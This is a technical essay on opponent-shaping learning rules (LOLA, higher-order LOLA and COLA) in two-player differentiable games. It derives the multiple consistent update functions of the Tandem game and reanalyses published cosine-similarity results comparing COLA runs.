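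Jakob Foerster and co-authors introduced a rule that looks ahead, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). A LOLA agent evaluates its loss at the point where the opponent will be after its next step, on the assumption that the opponent is a naive learner:

$$\Delta\theta_1 = -\alpha \nabla_1 \Bigl[ L^1\bigl(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 - \alpha\nabla_2 L^2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\bigr) \Bigr].$$

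The $\alpha$ inside the brackets is the look-ahead rate, the size of the step the agent assumes its opponent will take. Willi and colleagues set it equal to the agents' real learning rate.

In this formula $\theta_1$ affects the loss in two ways, so the chain rule gives two terms. The first is the ordinary gradient, taken at the opponent's anticipated position. The second is the shaping term, which measures how changing $\theta_1$ would alter the opponent's step and whether that would help player 1. This formula is "exact" LOLA. The original version used a first-order approximation of the anticipated loss, and the two versions behave alike in most of Willi and colleagues' games.

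Letcher and colleagues devised the Tandem game to show what the shaping term can do. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. To move together they need $x$ to be close to $-y$, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards:

$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

Both naive learners change their force by $-2\alpha(s - 1)$, where $s = x + y$, so they stop wherever $s = 1$. Every point on that line is a stable fixed point, meaning that gradient descent stops there and a matrix of second derivatives has no negative directions. After a small disturbance, naive learners with a small enough $\alpha$ return to the line, though not necessarily to the same point.

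LOLA agents don't stay at $s = 1$, where their total loss is 0. If rider 1 pushes slightly harder, a naive rider 2 would ease off, which would reduce rider 1's loss. The same holds with the riders swapped, so both push harder. With $\alpha = 0.1$, exact LOLA settles at $s \approx 1.31$, where the total loss is 0.82. Letcher and colleagues describe this behaviour as arrogant.

### An endless chain of assumptions

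When two LOLA agents play each other, each agent's update rule wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. The original LOLA paper already raised the question of whether agents could exploit LOLA by using higher-order corrections, and whether this would start an arms race.

Higher-order LOLA, or HOLA, makes the chain explicit. Write $h_1^n$ and $h_2^n$ for the two players' updates at order $n$. Willi and colleagues define each order from the one before:

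$$h_1^{n+1} = -\alpha\nabla_1\bigl[L^1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + h_2^n)\bigr], \qquad h_2^{n+1} = -\alpha\nabla_2\bigl[L^2(\theta_1 + h_1^n, \theta_2)\bigr],$$

starting from $h^{-1} = 0$, an opponent that stands still. HOLA0 is then naive learning, HOLA1 is LOLA, and HOLA2 is the right response to a LOLA agent. But two HOLA2 agents are still wrong about each other, because each expects to face a HOLA1 agent.

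As the order rises, the updates may converge to a limit, which Willi and colleagues call infinite-order LOLA. They proved that if the updates and their derivatives both converge at every point, the limiting functions respond correctly to each other, so the mistake disappears. In some games there is no limit, and where there is one, it is awkward to compute because each order differentiates the previous one.

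Schäfer and Anandkumar claimed in 2019 that competitive gradient descent, their method, gives this limit in a single formula. Willi and colleagues disproved this with the Tandem game. In that game, the formula gives both players the update $-2\alpha(s-1)/(1+2\alpha)$. If one player uses this update at $\alpha = 1$, the other player's right response differs from it by $4(s+2)/9$, so the two match only where $s = -2$.

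Chains of mutual prediction can also arise when agents predict actions instead of learning steps. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) considers agents that can read each other's decision rules. Each agent must have at least a small probability of acting without considering its opponent, so that the two don't predict each other forever.

### The consistency equations

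Instead of following the chain, Willi and colleagues state directly what its end should satisfy. Two update functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ are consistent if, for all values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

$$f_1(\theta_1,\theta_2) = -\alpha \nabla_1\bigl[L^1\bigl(\theta_1,\ \theta_2 + f_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)\bigr)\bigr],$$

$$f_2(\theta_1,\theta_2) = -\alpha \nabla_2\bigl[L^2\bigl(\theta_1 + f_1(\theta_1,\theta_2),\ \theta_2\bigr)\bigr].$$

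The unknowns $f_1$ and $f_2$ are functions, and the right-hand sides also contain their derivatives, because each player's update accounts for how the other's step would change. The equations are therefore differential equations, which commonly have many solutions.

COLA, or Consistent LOLA, represents $f_1$ and $f_2$ with two neural networks and trains them to satisfy the equations. Each training step samples random values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, feeds them to both networks, and calculates both sides of each equation. The loss is the squared difference between the two sides, summed over both equations and averaged over the sampled points, and gradient descent adjusts the networks' weights to reduce it. Once the loss stops falling, Willi and colleagues freeze the networks and use their outputs to train policies in the game.

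For games with polynomial losses, such as Tandem, each network has one hidden layer of eight ReLU units, so it computes a piecewise linear function. Training takes 120,000 steps, with eight points sampled per step, and both parameters range from −1 to 1. The other games use the larger networks and wider region described earlier, with 64 points per step.

In the Tandem game at $\alpha = 1$, the trained networks have an average consistency loss of about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, compared with 128 for LOLA. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma at the same look-ahead rate, COLA's loss is about 1.06, which is far below HOLA4's 381 but means the functions are only roughly consistent. A low loss is also evidence of consistency only in the sampled region, while the definition covers all parameter values.

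### Two solutions to the Tandem game

The two update functions compared earlier by their cosine similarity are Willi and colleagues' solutions to the Tandem game at $\alpha = 1$. In terms of $s$, with both riders using the same function, they are

$$f = -2(s+1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f = -\tfrac{1}{2}(s-2).$$

The coefficient of $s$ is −2 in one and −1/2 in the other, so "steep" and "shallow" are convenient names for them.

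To check the steep solution, suppose rider 1 expects rider 2 to change $y$ by $-2(s+1)$. Rider 1 then expects the forces to sum to $s - 2(s+1) = -(s+2)$, which gives an anticipated loss of $(s+2)^2 - 2x$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $x$ is $2(s+2) - 2 = 2(s+1)$, so a downhill step of size 1 changes $x$ by $-2(s+1)$, the same function that rider 1 expected of rider 2.

With the shallow solution, the anticipated sum is $s - \tfrac{1}{2}(s-2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(s+2)$, so the anticipated loss is $\tfrac{1}{4}(s+2)^2 - 2x$. Its derivative with respect to $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s+2) - 2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(s-2)$, and the downhill step is again the function rider 1 started with. The game is symmetric, so both checks also work for rider 2.

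Although both solutions satisfy the same equations, they lead to opposite results. Both riders change their force by $f$, so the sum moves from $s$ to $s + 2f$. Under the steep solution,

$$s \to s - 4(s+1) = -3s - 4.$$

Starting from 0, the sum goes to −4, 8, −28 and 80. It could rest at −1, but each step triples its distance from there. Under the shallow solution,

$$s \to s - (s - 2) = 2,$$

so the riders reach $s = 2$ in a single step from anywhere and stay there. The total loss is $2s^2 - 2s$, which is 4 at $s = 2$ and 0 at the stable fixed points. The riders have therefore learned to anticipate each other perfectly, and they are worse off than two naive learners who have settled at $s = 1$.

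### Which solution higher-order LOLA approaches

Willi and colleagues also give the two solutions for any positive $\alpha$. Their functions have the form $f = as + c$, with

$$a = \frac{-1-4\alpha \pm \sqrt{1+8\alpha}}{4\alpha},$$

and the intercept simplifies to $c = 2\alpha(1+a)$. The plus sign gives the shallow branch, where the slope is always between −1 and 0, and the minus sign gives the steep branch, where it is always below −1.

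As $\alpha$ shrinks, the shallow slope approaches $-2\alpha$, the slope for naive learning, so agents that barely look ahead update almost as they would under gradient descent. The steep slope is roughly $-1/(2\alpha)$ for small $\alpha$, so its magnitude grows without limit. Even if both agents look ahead only slightly, an agent on the steep branch takes huge steps because it expects its opponent to take huge steps too.

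Willi and colleagues don't analyse which branch HOLA approaches, but their definition is enough to work it out. If an agent expects the other to change its force by $as + c$, the anticipated sum is $(1+a)s + c$, and the agent's own response has a new slope and intercept:

$$a \to -2\alpha(1+a)^2, \qquad c \to 2\alpha - 2\alpha(1+a)c.$$

Each order of HOLA applies this rule once more. Near a branch, each application multiplies a small error in the slope by $-4\alpha(1+a)$. On the shallow branch this multiplier is $1 - \sqrt{1+8\alpha}$, which is between −1 and 0 only if $\alpha < 3/8$. On the steep branch it is $1 + \sqrt{1+8\alpha}$, which is always above 2. HOLA therefore approaches the shallow solution when $\alpha$ is below 3/8, but moves away from the steep solution after any small error, for every $\alpha$.

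At $\alpha = 0.3$, for instance, the slopes are −0.600, −0.096, −0.490 and −0.156, and they converge slowly to −0.297, alternating below and above it. At $\alpha = 0.5$, HOLA never converges. From order 1 onwards, it alternates between two functions that are each the right response to the other: $f = 1$, which adds one unit of force whatever the other rider does, and $f = -s$, which cancels the whole sum.

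The table compares this calculation with Willi and colleagues' published consistency losses, which are averages over 1,000 random points. Each cell gives the published figure, then the figure from the recursion in brackets.

| $\alpha$ | LOLA | HOLA2 | HOLA6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 (128) | 512 (512) | 131,072 (131,072) |
| 0.5 | 12.81 (13.33) | 14.05 (13.33) | 12.35 (13.33) |
| 0.3 | 2.61 (2.54) | 2.05 (2.09) | 0.66 (0.59) |
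| 0.1 | 0.08 (0.079) | 0.009 (0.0092) | 0.000002 (0.0000017) |

The match depends on assuming that the published table's middle column, labeled HOLA3, actually shows order 2, and that the difference between the two sides of each equation was divided by $\alpha$ before squaring. Under these assumptions, most of the remaining gaps are about the size that random sampling would produce. Losses fall from one column to the next when $\alpha$ is below the threshold of 3/8, stay about the same at 0.5, and grow rapidly at 1.

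The case of $\alpha = 1$ is a curious one. Naive learning has the slope $-2\alpha = -2$, which happens to be exactly the steep slope, so HOLA has the slope of a consistent solution from the start and keeps it at every order. Its intercept is wrong, however. The rule for the intercept becomes $c \to 2 + 2c$, and the value it would need is −2. HOLA starts at 2 and goes to 6, 14 and 30, doubling its distance from −2 each time. Willi and colleagues prove the same thing by induction, with the formula

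$$h^n = 2^{n+2} - 2(1+s).$$

A usable solution can exist even when HOLA fails to converge. Each step multiplies the riders' distance from their resting point by $1 + 2a$. For every positive $\alpha$, this factor is between −1 and 1 on the shallow branch, so the riders converge, and below −1 on the steep branch, so they diverge. In Willi and colleagues' experiments, the riders converged at $\alpha = 0.8$ under the update function COLA found, but not under LOLA or HOLA.

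### More solutions than the published two

Willi and colleagues proved that the Tandem game has several linear solutions, and two examples were enough for that. They didn't set out to list them all. HOLA's alternation at $\alpha = 0.5$ reveals another one, in which the riders have different functions:

$$f_1 = -s, \qquad f_2 = 1.$$

If rider 1 expects rider 2 to add 1 regardless, the anticipated loss is $(s+1)^2 - 2x$, and moving downhill by half the gradient gives an update of $-s$. If rider 2 expects rider 1 to cancel the sum, the squared term vanishes, leaving a loss of $-2y$, and the same rule gives an update of 1. Each rider's update is what the other expected, so both equations hold. The sum is 1 after the first step and stays there, but from then on rider 1 loses a unit of force per step while rider 2 gains one, so rider 1's loss rises forever and rider 2's falls forever. Swapping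 the riders gives the mirror image, as with the two pure equilibria of Chicken. Asymmetric pairs of this kind exist for every $\alpha$ above 3/8, the same threshold at which the shallow solution stops attracting HOLA.

There are also solutions that aren't linear. If both riders use the same function of $s$, then at $\alpha = 1$ the consistency equations reduce to

$$f = 2 - 2(s+f)(1+f'),$$

where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. Solving this gives

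$$(2f + s - 2)(f + 2s + 2)^2 = K$$

for any constant $K$. When $K = 0$, one of the factors has to be zero, which gives the shallow and steep solutions. Every positive $K$ gives one smooth solution defined for all $s$. It is close to the shallow solution when $s$ is large and positive, and to the steep solution when $s$ is large and negative.

With $K = 64$, for example, $f$ is zero at $s = 3$. Nearby riders converge to that point, because each step multiplies their distance from it by about −1/3, and their total loss there is 12. Other values of $K$ can put this resting point at any other $s$ above 2, so consistency alone doesn't determine where the riders end up. In the Tandem game, HOLA starts from a linear function and each order produces another linear function, so it doesn't find these curved solutions.

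### A game with one linear solution

The game with losses $xy$ and $-xy$, which Willi and colleagues call the Hamiltonian game, behaves differently. They proved that it has exactly one pair of linear consistent functions for each $\alpha$:

$$f_1 = -\frac{\alpha(y + 2\alpha x)}{1+2\alpha^2}, \qquad f_2 = -\frac{\alpha(-x + 2\alpha y)}{1+2\alpha^2}.$$

For the Hamiltonian game, the proof substitutes one consistency equation into the other and compares the coefficients of $x$ and $y$ and the constant term in $f_1$. The opponent's position appears only to the first power in the loss, so each coefficient satisfies a linear equation with a single solution. In the Tandem game, the loss squares the opponent's anticipated position, so the slope satisfies a quadratic equation with two solutions.

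The theorem covers linear functions, but the same substitution also rules out other polynomials. If two solutions differed by a term $kx^py^q$ in $f_1$, then $k$ would have to satisfy $k = -\alpha^2(p+1)(q+1)k$. The multiplier $-\alpha^2(p+1)(q+1)$ is negative whenever $p$ and $q$ are zero or more, so $k$ must be 0.

With the consistent functions, each step multiplies the players' squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) by $(1+\alpha^2)/(1+2\alpha^2)^2$, which is always below 1 and falls as $\alpha$ rises. At $\alpha = 1$, this factor is 2/9, whereas naive learning and LOLA both double the squared distance. LOLA's update is $-\alpha(y + 2\alpha x)$ for player 1 and $-\alpha(-x + 2\alpha y)$ for player 2. It differs from the consistent update only in length, which is too large by a factor of $1 + 2\alpha^2$, or three at $\alpha = 1$.

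HOLA converges to the consistent pair when $\alpha$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. Willi and colleagues put the threshold between 0.1 and 0.4, based on published HOLA losses that don't fit their formulas. At $\alpha = 0.5$, LOLA's published loss is 12.67, but the formulas give about 0.17. The published value is close to the one for the Tandem game, so the table may contain figures from the wrong game.

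### Why consistency doesn't preserve stable fixed points

In the Tandem game, riders leave stable fixed points even when their update functions are consistent. The steep solution gives −4 everywhere on the line $s = 1$, and the shallow solution gives 1/2, so riders who start at a stable fixed point leave it immediately under either. LOLA's false assumption about the opponent is therefore not the reason it leaves these points, though researchers had suspected so before COLA. Willi and colleagues also proved that, for any positive $\alpha$, no linear consistent solution to this game preserves more than one of its infinitely many stable fixed points.

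The curved solutions don't help, because those with a positive $K$ come to rest above $s = 2$, and those with a negative $K$ that are defined for all $s$ come to rest below $s = -1$.

Riders who anticipate each other correctly still have a reason to push. On the shallow branch, a rider who adds a unit of force correctly expects the other's next step to be lower by $|a|$, so the extra force seems to raise the sum by only $1 - |a|$. Pushing therefore seems less harmful to both riders, and they settle only when $s = 1/(1+a)$, which is always above 1. Their total loss is then exactly $4\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is 0.4, compared with 0.82 for LOLA, so consistency roughly halves the loss.

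Other rules do preserve the fixed points, but they have drawbacks. One is LookAhead, which anticipates the opponent's step but ignores its own influence on that step. Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead converges to a stable fixed point if it starts nearby, the step size is small enough, and the matrix of second derivatives at that point is invertible. But because LookAhead lacks the shaping term, its agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues' own method, Stable Opponent Shaping, reduces the shaping term when it conflicts with LookAhead or when the players are close to a fixed point. This restores the convergence guarantee and still produces tit-for-tat, but the agents still assume that they face naive learners.

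### Several update functions and several equilibria

An equilibrium is a single combination of policies, while an update function gives a direction of change at every combination, so we can learn little about how many consistent update functions a game has by counting its equilibria. The Tandem game has infinitely many equilibria, since neither rider can gain by changing only their own force when $s = 1$. It also has several consistent update functions, but these don't correspond to the equilibria, and none of the solutions above stops at an equilibrium.

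A single update function can lead to different final policies, as gradient ascent does in Chicken. Under the shallow solution at $\alpha = 1$, riders who start at (0, 0) stop at (1, 1), where each has a loss of 2. If they start at (1, −1), they stop at (2, 0), with losses of 0 and 4. Both pairs use the same consistent function, and $s = 2$ in both cases, but the function preserves the difference between the two riders' forces. Different update functions can also stop at the same points, as naive learning and competitive gradient descent do.

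When we train COLA with several random seeds, we can ask whether the runs learned the same update functions and, separately, whether policies trained with those functions reach the same outcome. The update functions must be compared at the same look-ahead rate $\alpha$, because changing $\alpha$ changes the equations.

### Later work on existence and uniqueness

Willi and colleagues left open whether the consistency equations have a solution in every game. The closest later results are about consistent conjectures, an older idea from economics. Each firm has a conjecture about how its rival's action depends on its own, and the conjectures are consistent if they match how the rivals actually respond.

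In *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (2023), Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues studied two-player games with quadratic costs and linear conjectures that can include a constant term. Finding consistent conjectures in these games means solving a pair of quadratic matrix equations. If each player's action is a single number, there are normally two solutions. When players repeatedly update their conjectures to match each other's responses, the conjectures move toward one solution and away from the other. If one player's action has two components and the other's has three, there can be ten candidate solutions, but only one is stable if the relevant eigenvalues separate cleanly by size. In numerical tests with up to 60 components per player, the updates converged to the stable solution every time.

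This resembles HOLA in the Tandem game when $\alpha$ is below 3/8, but the theorem doesn't cover that game because it requires each player's matrix of cost coefficients to be invertible, and in the Tandem game it isn't. The theorem also excludes the Hamiltonian game, where a player's cost has no squared term in its own action. The conjectures are about actions rather than learning steps. And uniqueness here means that only one solution is stable under a particular updating process. COLA instead uses gradient descent on the consistency loss, so it could still converge to a solution that is unstable under repeated updating.

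General results are scarce even for conjectures about actions. In *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games*, Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne (2025) note that the known existence results mostly depend on special settings, such as particular Cournot duopolies, voluntary contributions to a public good, and electricity markets. They add that without the consistency requirement, any point is an equilibrium under some set of conjectures. Economists introduced consistency to narrow the choice, but in the Tandem game a similar requirement still leaves infinitely many solutions.

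COLA doesn't correct a second false assumption. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) observes that agents like these anticipate the opponent's next step but assume their own parameters stay fixed. It gives an equation in which each agent anticipates both players' steps. Applying it to the Tandem game at $\alpha = 1$ gives the condition $a = -2(1+2a)^2$ for the slope, which again has two solutions, about −0.30 and −0.82. This time the riders converge under both, so the choice between solutions determines where they settle rather than whether they settle. They rest at $s \approx 1.78$ with a total loss of 2.78 under one, and at $s \approx -0.28$ with a total loss of 0.72 under the other.

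Cooijmans and colleagues' method learns to estimate the long-term value of each combination of policies, and it builds consistency into the definition of that value. Other shaping methods avoid solving for consistent update functions. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the opponent more often chooses actions with higher estimated long-term value, and shapes those estimates without predicting any learning step. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent learns from experience how its behaviour affects the opponent's later updates.

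## What did comparing update functions across runs show?

Willi and colleagues trained COLA's two networks from scratch five times and measured how closely the learned update functions pointed in the same direction. They did this in matching pennies and in the Tandem game, at two look-ahead rates each. Their results for the average cosine similarity between runs were:

| Game | At the lower look-ahead rate | At the higher look-ahead rate |
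|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 1.00 (α = 0.1) | 0.98 (α = 1) |
| Matching pennies | 0.99 (α = 0.5) | 0.97 (α = 10) |

They concluded that COLA tends to find similar solutions in different runs, although the theory allows several, and they repeat this in their conference slides. Their other similarity tables average over points, usually 1,000, drawn uniformly from the training region, and this comparison presumably does the same. They don't say whether they compared all ten pairs of runs or what the error bars, all 0.01 or less, measure.

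### Which solution the Tandem runs found

A cosine of 0.98 is hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between different solutions. For comparison, the steep and shallow solutions of the Tandem game at α = 1 have an average cosine of −0.75 over the training square, as calculated earlier.

If four runs had found one branch and the fifth had found the other, four of the ten pairs would have scored −0.75 and the average would have been 0.30. A three-two split would have averaged −0.05. The observed average was 0.98, which rules out both splits, so the five runs took the same branch. At α = 0.1 the two branches have an average cosine of about 0.01, so a split would also have pulled the score there well below the observed 1.00.

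Another of Willi and colleagues' tables shows which branch the runs learned. It compares ten COLA runs with LOLA and two higher-order versions of it, and at α = 1 the average similarity was 0.94 ± 0.04 for all three. LOLA's update at this rate is $6 - 2s$. Since $s$ never exceeds 2 in the training square, neither this update nor the shallow solution, $\tfrac{1}{2}(2-s)$, is ever negative there. The shallow solution would therefore score 1 against LOLA, and the steep one −0.75. A single steep run among the ten would have lowered the average to 0.83 at most, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so all ten must have been on or near the shallow branch, which takes the riders to $s = 2$.

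The same calculation works at other rates. Each cell below gives the similarity the shallow solution would have, with the published figure for the ten runs in brackets.

| α | LOLA | HOLA3 | HOLA6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 (0.95 ± 0.01) | 0.99 (0.99 ± 0.01) | 1.00 (0.99 ± 0.01) |
| 0.3 | 0.92 (0.92 ± 0.01) | 0.92 (0.91 ± 0.01) | 0.81 (0.80 ± 0.01) |
| 0.5 | 0.96 (0.88 ± 0.12) | 0.96 (0.88 ± 0.12) | 0.04 (0.08 ± 0.13) |
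| 1 | 1.00 (0.94 ± 0.04) | 1.00 (0.94 ± 0.04) | 1.00 (0.94 ± 0.04) |

The middle column fits order 3, as labeled, unlike the corresponding column of the published loss table. At α = 0.1 and 0.3, the fit is close enough to leave little doubt that the runs found the shallow solution, at least in direction. The other two rows don't fit as well.

At α = 1 the gap between 1.00 and 0.94 is too large to put down to imprecise training, because the consistency loss was almost zero. There is a simpler explanation. At this rate the shallow solution belongs to a whole family of exact solutions,

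$$f_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2-s) + w, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2-s) - w,$$

for any constant $w$. If rider 1 expects $f_2$, the anticipated sum is $\tfrac{1}{2}s + 1 - w$, and a downhill step of size 1 is exactly $f_1$. The same check works for rider 2. With $w = 1/4$, the average similarity to LOLA is 0.94. The runs may therefore have found slightly different members of one family, which would also explain why the ten scores varied.

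### The odd case of α = 0.5

The row for α = 0.5 is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that runs agree. The losses there were about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, so every run had solved the equations almost perfectly. If all ten had found the same function, they would have been almost equally similar to LOLA, but their similarity had a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs. Willi and colleagues didn't include this rate in their direct comparison of runs.

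One candidate is the asymmetric solution in which one rider's update is $-s$ and the other's is 1. Its similarity to LOLA is 0.58 and to HOLA6 is 0.34. If two of the ten runs had reached it or its mirror image, and the other eight had reached the shallow solution, the averages would be 0.89 and 0.10, close to the published 0.88 and 0.08. The standard deviations would be about 0.15 and 0.12, compared with the published 0.12 and 0.13. Asymmetric pairs like this exist only above α = 3/8, which may be why the runs at α = 0.1 and 0.3 show so little spread.

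This is a reconstruction from averages, and other mixtures could fit too. For instance, α = 0.5 also allows

$$f_1 = c - x, \qquad f_2 = 1 - c - y$$

for any constant $c$. Under this solution the riders jump straight to $(c, 1-c)$, which is a stable fixed point, and stay there. (That doesn't conflict with Willi and colleagues' theorem, which rules out linear solutions that preserve more than one such point.) With $c = 1/2$, its similarity to LOLA is again 0.58.

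If some runs did find these alternatives, the riders' losses differ between runs. The shallow solution at α = 0.5 gives them a total loss of 2. The solution just described gives them a total loss of 0, and the asymmetric pair makes one rider's loss rise forever while the other's falls. The published data support agreement between runs at α = 0.1, 0.3 and 1, apart from the small shifts at α = 1, and probably show disagreement at α = 0.5.

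The Hamiltonian game, by contrast, has exactly one pair of linear consistent functions, and LOLA's update differs from that pair only in length. Ten COLA runs all had a similarity to LOLA of 1.00 at each of the five rates tested.

### Why training might favour the shallow branch

The starting weights are one possible reason. Neural networks usually start with small weights, so their outputs start near zero, and the shallow solution is closer to zero than the steep one. At α = 1, the root-mean-square size of each rider's update over the training square is 1.08 for the shallow solution and 2.58 for the steep one.

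For example, suppose that in a simplified version of COLA both riders use the same straight line, $f = as + c$. Training starts at $a = c = 0$ and uses gradient descent with small steps to reduce the consistency loss at α = 1. The slope falls from 0 and settles at −1/2, the shallow solution, without getting near the steep slope of −2.

That is a calculation about two numbers, and nobody appears to have tested the explanation on COLA's networks. Work on other equations makes it plausible. In *Improved Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Model Ensembles* (2022), two networks were trained to solve a convection equation, which describes how a flow carries a quantity along. They differed only in their random seeds but reached different wrong answers. Each had the correct solution near the initial conditions and a simpler one further away, which also satisfied the equation well. Training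 can therefore be drawn to simple solutions, but different seeds can still lead to different results. *Hierarchical randomized neural networks for efficiently and accurately finding multiple solutions* (2026) reports that random starting values can uncover several solutions to one nonlinear equation, and its method constructs new starting guesses from a solution already found. A similar method could show whether COLA ever settles on the steep branch.

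### The claim about the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Willi and colleagues also infer that COLA finds similar solutions in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but they didn't compare those runs with each other. They compared ten runs with LOLA and its higher orders, and relied on the small standard deviations:

| α | Similarity to LOLA | Similarity to HOLA2 | Similarity to HOLA4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.63 ± 0.01 | 0.46 ± 0.03 |
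| 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |

Two runs can be equally similar to a third function without being similar to each other, just as two towns can each be 100 km from a third and still be 200 km apart. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the exact limit. If two vectors have cosines $c_1$ and $c_2$ with a third, the cosine between them is at least

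$$c_1 c_2 - \sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)}.$$

When both cosines equal $c$, this simplifies to $2c^2 - 1$. The limit also holds for averages over many sampled points, because the expression is convex in $c_1$ and $c_2$.

At α = 0.03 the limit is $2(0.97)^2 - 1 = 0.88$, so any two runs must be similar and the inference is sound. At α = 1 the limit is only $2(0.73)^2 - 1 = 0.07$, so two runs could be almost at right angles. The two players' updates in this game contain ten numbers, so runs can differ from LOLA in many ways. If their differences from LOLA were unrelated, their similarity to each other would be around $0.73^2 = 0.53$.

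The other two columns narrow the possibilities, but how much they narrow them depends on the angles between LOLA, HOLA2 and HOLA4, which the paper doesn't give. The runs may well be similar at α = 1. We would expect a small standard deviation if they were, but that alone doesn't show that they are.

Two different solutions can be equally similar to LOLA. In the Tandem family at α = 1, a solution with $w = 1/4$ and one with $w = -1/4$ both have a similarity of 0.94 to LOLA, so the standard deviation of these similarities is zero, but their similarity to each other is only 0.79.

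In the prisoner's dilemma at α = 1, COLA's networks satisfy the consistency equations only roughly. Even a direct comparison of update functions across runs would therefore show only whether training is repeatable, not whether the equations have one solution that training tends to reach.

### What cosine similarity leaves out

Most obviously, the similarity score doesn't measure the size of an update. In the Tandem game at α = 1, HOLA6 has a similarity of 0.94 to COLA, the same as LOLA. But when both riders' forces are 0, HOLA6 adds 254 to each force, while the shallow solution adds 1. HOLA6's consistency loss is 131,072.

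This could also hide differences between COLA runs. At α = 0.1, the steep and shallow solutions cross at $s = -0.2$. The networks used here compute functions made of straight pieces, so one could follow the steep solution to the left of that point and the shallow one to the right. This hybrid would satisfy the equations everywhere except on the line where the pieces meet. Both solutions are positive to the left of −0.2, so the hybrid has a cosine of exactly 1 with the shallow solution throughout the square, even though its update is 27 times as large in the corner where $x = y = -1$. Runs could therefore score 1.00 at α = 0.1 even if some learned the hybrid and others learned the shallow solution.

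Small differences in direction can also build up. If two runs at α = 1 found solutions with $w = 0.05$ and $w = -0.05$, their average similarity would be 0.98, the same as the published score. In both runs, the riders reach $s = 2$ after one step, with a total loss of 4. But in the first run, rider 1 then gains 0.05 units of force per step and rider 2 loses as much. After 100 steps, rider 1's loss has fallen by 10 and rider 2's has risen by 10. In the second run, these changes are reversed. The total loss stays at 4 in both runs, so a plot of the average loss would not show the difference either.

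The reverse happens in Chicken, where quite different update functions lead to the same outcome. At α = 0.5, COLA's similarity is 0.54 to exact LOLA and 0.64 to HOLA4, but both drivers learn to swerve under all three methods. Willi and colleagues also plotted HOLA4's updates at a high look-ahead rate and found them erratic around the point where both drivers swerve half the time. HOLA4 still appeared to reach swerving consistently, and they note that the look of the update field does not necessarily predict behaviour in the game.

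### How far the result generalises

Matching pennies is a weaker test than Tandem because it is a zero-sum game with a single equilibrium, and nobody has shown that its consistency equations have more than one solution. At α = 0.5, COLA's updates also have a similarity of 1.00 to LOLA's, so the runs could hardly have differed from each other. The result at α = 10 is more informative. Similarity to LOLA is 0.90 there, so by Schubert's limit the similarity between two runs could have been as low as 0.62, but it was 0.97.

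Both games are also tiny, with one parameter per player, so an update is just two numbers. An update in the prisoner's dilemma has ten, and COLA already has trouble finding consistent functions there at a high look-ahead rate. Scaling to a policy network with thousands of parameters would be far harder, and Willi and colleagues leave that to future work.

Five agreeing runs are also too few to rule out another solution that training reaches 45% of the time, by the calculation given earlier for missed equilibria. The ten runs compared with LOLA are stronger evidence, but they could still miss a solution that training reaches 25% of the time.

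### A stronger test

The experiment would be easy to extend because the *Accompanying repository for COLA* contains a notebook that trains the networks and plots their consistency loss and update fields. There appears to be no published replication of the comparison between runs.

Agreement among 59 runs per setting would rule out any alternative that training reaches more than 5% of the time. Tandem at α = 0.5 is the obvious setting to start with, because the published spread suggests that runs already differ there. Some runs should start with larger weights, and some from networks first fitted to the steep solution. If the runs fitted to the steep solution stay on that branch, ordinary runs agree because of where they start. If they move to the shallow branch, something about the training process favours it. Varying the sampled region would also help, since a larger or shifted region changes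 both what the networks learn and how much each difference between them counts in the average.

The comparison should cover magnitude as well as direction. A simple measure is the length of the difference between two updates divided by the length of one of them. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested the effect of magnitude separately in Stag Hunt experiments that added an opponent-shaping correction to ordinary gradient learning. The correction had an average cosine of 0.83 with the direction of the stag equilibrium. To check whether larger steps explained the results, they increased the step size of ordinary gradient learning until its early updates matched the average size of those with the correction. Ordinary learning then reached stag from only 27.2% of starts, compared with 43.3% with the correction.

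Update functions from different runs can also be tested in play, as policies are in cross-play, by giving rider 1 a function from one run and rider 2 a function from another. This could show mismatches directly. For example, at α = 1, if one rider uses the shallow solution and the other uses the steep one, each step multiplies the distance from their resting point by 1.5, so they never settle.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, made this kind of comparison for a different learned rule, DUOS. After each match, a network uses the agent's own experience to update the agent's policy. The network is trained to maximize the agent's payoff over a series of matches, not for consistency. Each series starts from a random policy, so pairing two agents tests their learning rules rather than strategies learned beforehand.

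In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the rule both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8% by the end. When Lee and colleagues paired rules from different training seeds, cooperation grew similarly. They trained five seeds and didn't measure the angle between the rules, so the rules may differ in ways that don't affect cooperation. But the test shows that rules from separate runs can learn to cooperate with each other, which the cosine between two rules can't show.

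Lee and colleagues cite COLA but didn't include it in their tournaments. Their attempts to reproduce other shaping methods show how much results can depend on the seed. Exact LOLA scored close to its published result, but they reproduced LOQA's published result in only one of three seeds with the settings in LOQA's paper, and in none of three with the settings in its released code. Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs.

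## Can training be steered to a chosen equilibrium?

Opponent shaping changes where learning ends, so designers can use it to make a preferred equilibrium more likely. They can also change the objective so that it has fewer solutions, rule out choices that depend on arbitrary labels, or keep agents' behavior close to human habits.

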